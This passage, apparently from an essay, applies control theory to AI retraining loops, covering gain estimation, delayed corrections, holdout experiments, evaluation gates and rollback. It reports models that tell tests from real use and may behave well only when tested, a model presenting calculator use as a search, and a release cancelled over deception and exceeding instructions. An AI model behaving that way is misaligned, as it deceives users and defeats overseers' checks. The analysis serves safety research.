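One of that system's tasks is to guess a hidden number, so the target is exact. Developers can't measure how far a chat model is from "helpful and honest" as a number, but they can set limits on particular behaviours, such as a maximum rate of sycophantic answers. The target is then a region, and a model can stay inside it while harms that developers set no limits on get worse.

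Critics of the proposal also doubt that control theory adds much. Engineers need controllers because they can't set a system's state directly, whereas AI developers can change any weight. The critics argue that developers with a reliable measure of alignment could just train on it. But training on a measure tends to make it unreliable, as OpenAI found with thumbs-up clicks, so it makes sense to keep some measures out of training and use them only to decide when to intervene.

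A controller can't correct an error that its sensor misses. Similarly, *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) treats the reward model in RLHF as a regulator of the policy and argues that the reward model's accuracy and coverage limit how well aligned the policy can be.

The most serious objection is that the model may learn to influence the sensor. This can happen without the model planning it, because developers who keep the versions that do well on a test may be keeping versions that behave well only on tests. Models can often distinguish tests from real use. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified almost all the examples from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

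*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies safety engineering methods to AI, likewise warns that a controller may receive partial, wrong or manipulated information. If that information shows no error, the controller does nothing, however fast it is.

A model's behaviour may also change abruptly when it gains a new ability. If the growth factor jumps from 1.1 to 1.5, the 20% correction leaves a factor of 1.3, and the deviation grows again.

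### Estimating the loop gain

Developers could choose the size of a correction more safely if they knew the loop gain. In Hardt's recursion, where each new model is a fixed amount plus ρ times the previous one, the ratio of two successive changes gives the gain, as in the watch-time example:

ρ = (f(t+2) − f(t+1)) / (f(t+1) − f(t)).

Suppose some measure of the model goes from 1.0 to 1.6 and then 1.96. The changes are 0.6 and 0.36, so the gain, which is the ratio of the second change to the first, is 0.6, and the measure will settle at 1 + 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. If training includes the penalty δ, this gain equals b/(1 + δ), where b is the strength of the model's influence. With δ = 1, b is 1.2, so dropping the penalty would raise the gain to 1.2 and make the loop unstable.

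If each of the three measurements can be off by 0.05, each change between them can be off by 0.1. The gain could then be as low as 0.26/0.7, or 0.37, and as high as 0.46/0.5, or 0.92. Removing more than half of any deviation takes one round at the low gain and nine at the high gain. The final value could be anywhere from about 2.0 to 7.3.

The estimate gets worse as the loop settles, because the changes become smaller relative to the noise. Developers could deliberately make a larger change to get a clearer reading, but users would then experience its effects.

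A single ratio can also hide an unstable part of the loop. To combine many predictions into one estimate, Hardt multiplies each prediction's two successive changes, adds the products, and divides by the sum of the squared first changes. Suppose one video's prediction changes by 1 and then 0.3, while another's changes by 0.1 and then 0.12. The combined estimate is 0.31, although the second video has a gain of 1.2. Calculating a separate ratio for each video would reveal this if the predictions don't affect each other. If they do, a linear model with d parameters needs at least d + 1 updates to identify all the effects. At five updates a year, a model with ten parameters would need more than two years.

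The method assumes that nothing else changes in the meantime. If the fixed amount c and the gain ρ can both vary from round to round, so that f(t+1) = c(t) + ρ(t)·f(t), the second change becomes

f(t+2) − f(t+1) = ρ(t+1)·(f(t+1) − f(t)) + (ρ(t+1) − ρ(t))·f(t) + (c(t+1) − c(t)).

The ratio no longer isolates the gain if c changes between rounds. The sequence 1.0, 1.6, 1.96 fits a stable loop with ρ = 0.6 and c = 1, but it fits equally well an unstable loop with ρ = 1.1 and c falling from 0.5 to 0.2, perhaps because new users arrived with different tastes. A developer who changes the reward between rounds creates the same ambiguity.

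Statistical tests of stability also have this problem. In the test by Han and colleagues, the chance of a misleading average is at most e^(−2M·β²/R²), where M is the number of independent runs, β is the size of the error, and R is the range of possible values. For an error of a tenth of the range, lowering this bound to 5% takes 150 runs. Longer runs don't lower it, and a company's history with its users counts as only one run.

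### Measuring influence with experiments

A comparison group helps because the same events affect both groups. Besides A/B tests, developers can use holdouts, in which a small random group of users stays on the old model for months.

Researchers have used similar comparisons to measure the influence of online platforms. *Performative Power* (2022) defines a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's behaviour that the firm could cause with the actions open to it. It uses an observational study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, who found that moving an ad from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per impression to a base of about 0.0233, a 21% increase. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a later randomised experiment that used a browser extension to estimate how the position of content in online search affects clicks.

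These experiments give a lower limit on a firm's influence, because an untested action might have a larger effect. A stability proof needs an upper limit on L, people's sensitivity to the model. So a large effect in an A/B test is a useful warning, but a small one doesn't prove that the loop is stable.

The tests are also accurate only if one user's model doesn't affect other users. Suppose a new chatbot makes its users 4 points more likely to use a certain phrase, and would add another 6 points through friends and colleagues if everyone had it. If half of all users have the new model, both groups pick up 3 points from the people around them. The new model's users are then up 7 points and the others 3, so the test shows a difference of 4 points, but a full release would cause a rise of 10. Assigning whole workplaces or towns to one model would capture more of the spread but leave fewer groups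 to compare.

Slow effects take long tests to measure. If an effect closes 5% of the remaining gap to its full size each week, a two-week test captures only about 10% of it, while a six-month holdout captures about 74%. Keeping people on an old model for that long has drawbacks, especially if the new one fixes a safety problem.

An ordinary A/B test measures how a model affects people, but not how their reactions affect the next model. To measure the whole loop, a developer could start with two slightly different models, give each its own random group of users, and retrain each only on its own group's data. In Hardt's recursion, anything that changes in the same way for both groups cancels out of the difference between the models. In the unstable loop above, models that start at 1.0 and 1.2 go to 1.6 and 1.82, then to 1.96 and 2.202. The gap grows from 0.2 to 0.22 and then 0.242, which gives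 the correct gain of 1.1. However, each model has only part of the data to learn from, and the two groups must not influence each other.

### Corrections that arrive late

Late ratings made the errors grow in the answer-length example, and an accurate sensor doesn't prevent this. To see how much delay a loop can tolerate, let e(t) be the error in round t, and suppose that each round corrects a share k of the error that existed n rounds earlier:

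e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t − n).

With k = 0.8 and an error that has been steady at 100, the results are:

| Round | No delay | One round of delay | Two rounds of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | −60 | −60 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −76 | −140 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −28 | −156 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 33 | −108 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 55 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.001 | 29 | 129 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | −15 | 215 |

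With one round of delay, the error swings back and forth but dies out. With two, the swings grow because the developer keeps correcting an error that has already gone. For n rounds of delay, the loop is stable only if k is below 2·sin(90°/(2n + 1)), which is 100% for one round and about 62% for two.

A loop like Cursor's, with a new version every five hours, can respond quickly to outcomes that are known within hours. If the developer cares about whether code causes bugs three weeks later, the delay is about 100 rounds and the limit on k falls to 1.6%. With k at a safer 1%, a steady drift of 1 unit per round leaves a lasting error of 100 units.

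Waiting for results can therefore reduce the error faster than constant adjustment. If the developer corrects 80% of the error, stops retraining for three weeks until the results are in, and then corrects again, the error falls to 20% of its original size after three weeks and 4% after six. Developers can wait like this because a model, unlike a plane in flight, can be frozen. This works as long as the frozen model isn't doing harm and people's habits don't change much during the wait.

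### Gates, staged release and rollback

Engineers sometimes pair a controller they can't fully verify with a simple fallback. In a retraining loop, the fallback is usually the previous version of the model. An evaluation gate releases a new version only if it passes certain tests, and otherwise keeps the old one in service.

A gate keeps the measured behaviour of every released version within limits, whatever the loop gain, but it doesn't make the loop converge. Suppose a gate in the overreacting loop for answer length rejects models that average less than 100 or more than 350 words. A model that averages 300 words leads to a successor that averages 80, which the gate rejects. If the developer keeps retraining on data from the 300-word model, every new candidate fails too, and the average released answer stays 100 words above equilibrium.

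OpenAI now includes replayed conversations among its tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how researchers at the company took conversations with an earlier model, removed its last answer, and had the new model write a replacement. They used the results to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release. When the rate of a kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests built from difficult prompts. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4, which was off by a factor of 21, was for how often the model would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

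The replays come from people who were talking to the old model, so they can't show how people will react to the new one. After release, the researchers partly checked how much this mattered by running GPT-5.4 on prompts from its own period and on prompts from GPT-5.2's period. If everything else, including tools, had been simulated perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is one of the few measurements of how users' prompts shift between real models, but it covers only one change of model and doesn't separate the model's influence from everything else that changed in those months.

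Gates do sometimes stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't meet the company's safety standards, according to a New York Times report summarised in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). The model was more likely than its predecessors to deceive and to exceed its instructions. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) welcomed the decision but argued that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

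OpenAI has since added checks at earlier stages. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those in aviation, but the company calls that an aspiration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. An order to halt stops a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This is a very fast actuator, but it may still take weeks to notice a problem in users.

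Outside testers can add measurements that the developer doesn't control. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

Gradual decline can still get past a gate. If the gate accepts versions up to 1% worse than the last, quality can fall by 39% in 50 rounds, which would take about ten days at Cursor's pace. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar drift in agents that learn from experience, with no detectable anomaly at any single step. Comparing each version with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor would catch this decline if the tests measure it.

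Rare failures are harder to catch. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad version will pass a test. If the test misses 10% of bad versions, and the misses are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten bad versions will pass.

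Staged release starts with a small share of users, which limits the harm from problems the gate misses. This works only if each stage lasts long enough for the problem to appear. The rollout of the sycophantic GPT-4o took two days, and staff recognised the problem two days after it finished.

Rolling back to an earlier model limits how long people are exposed to the bad version, but it doesn't undo any lasting effects on users. The bad version's conversations may also still be in the training data, and the next model will learn from them unless the developer removes them. The developer also has to change whatever caused the problem, or it will recur when the old model is retrained.
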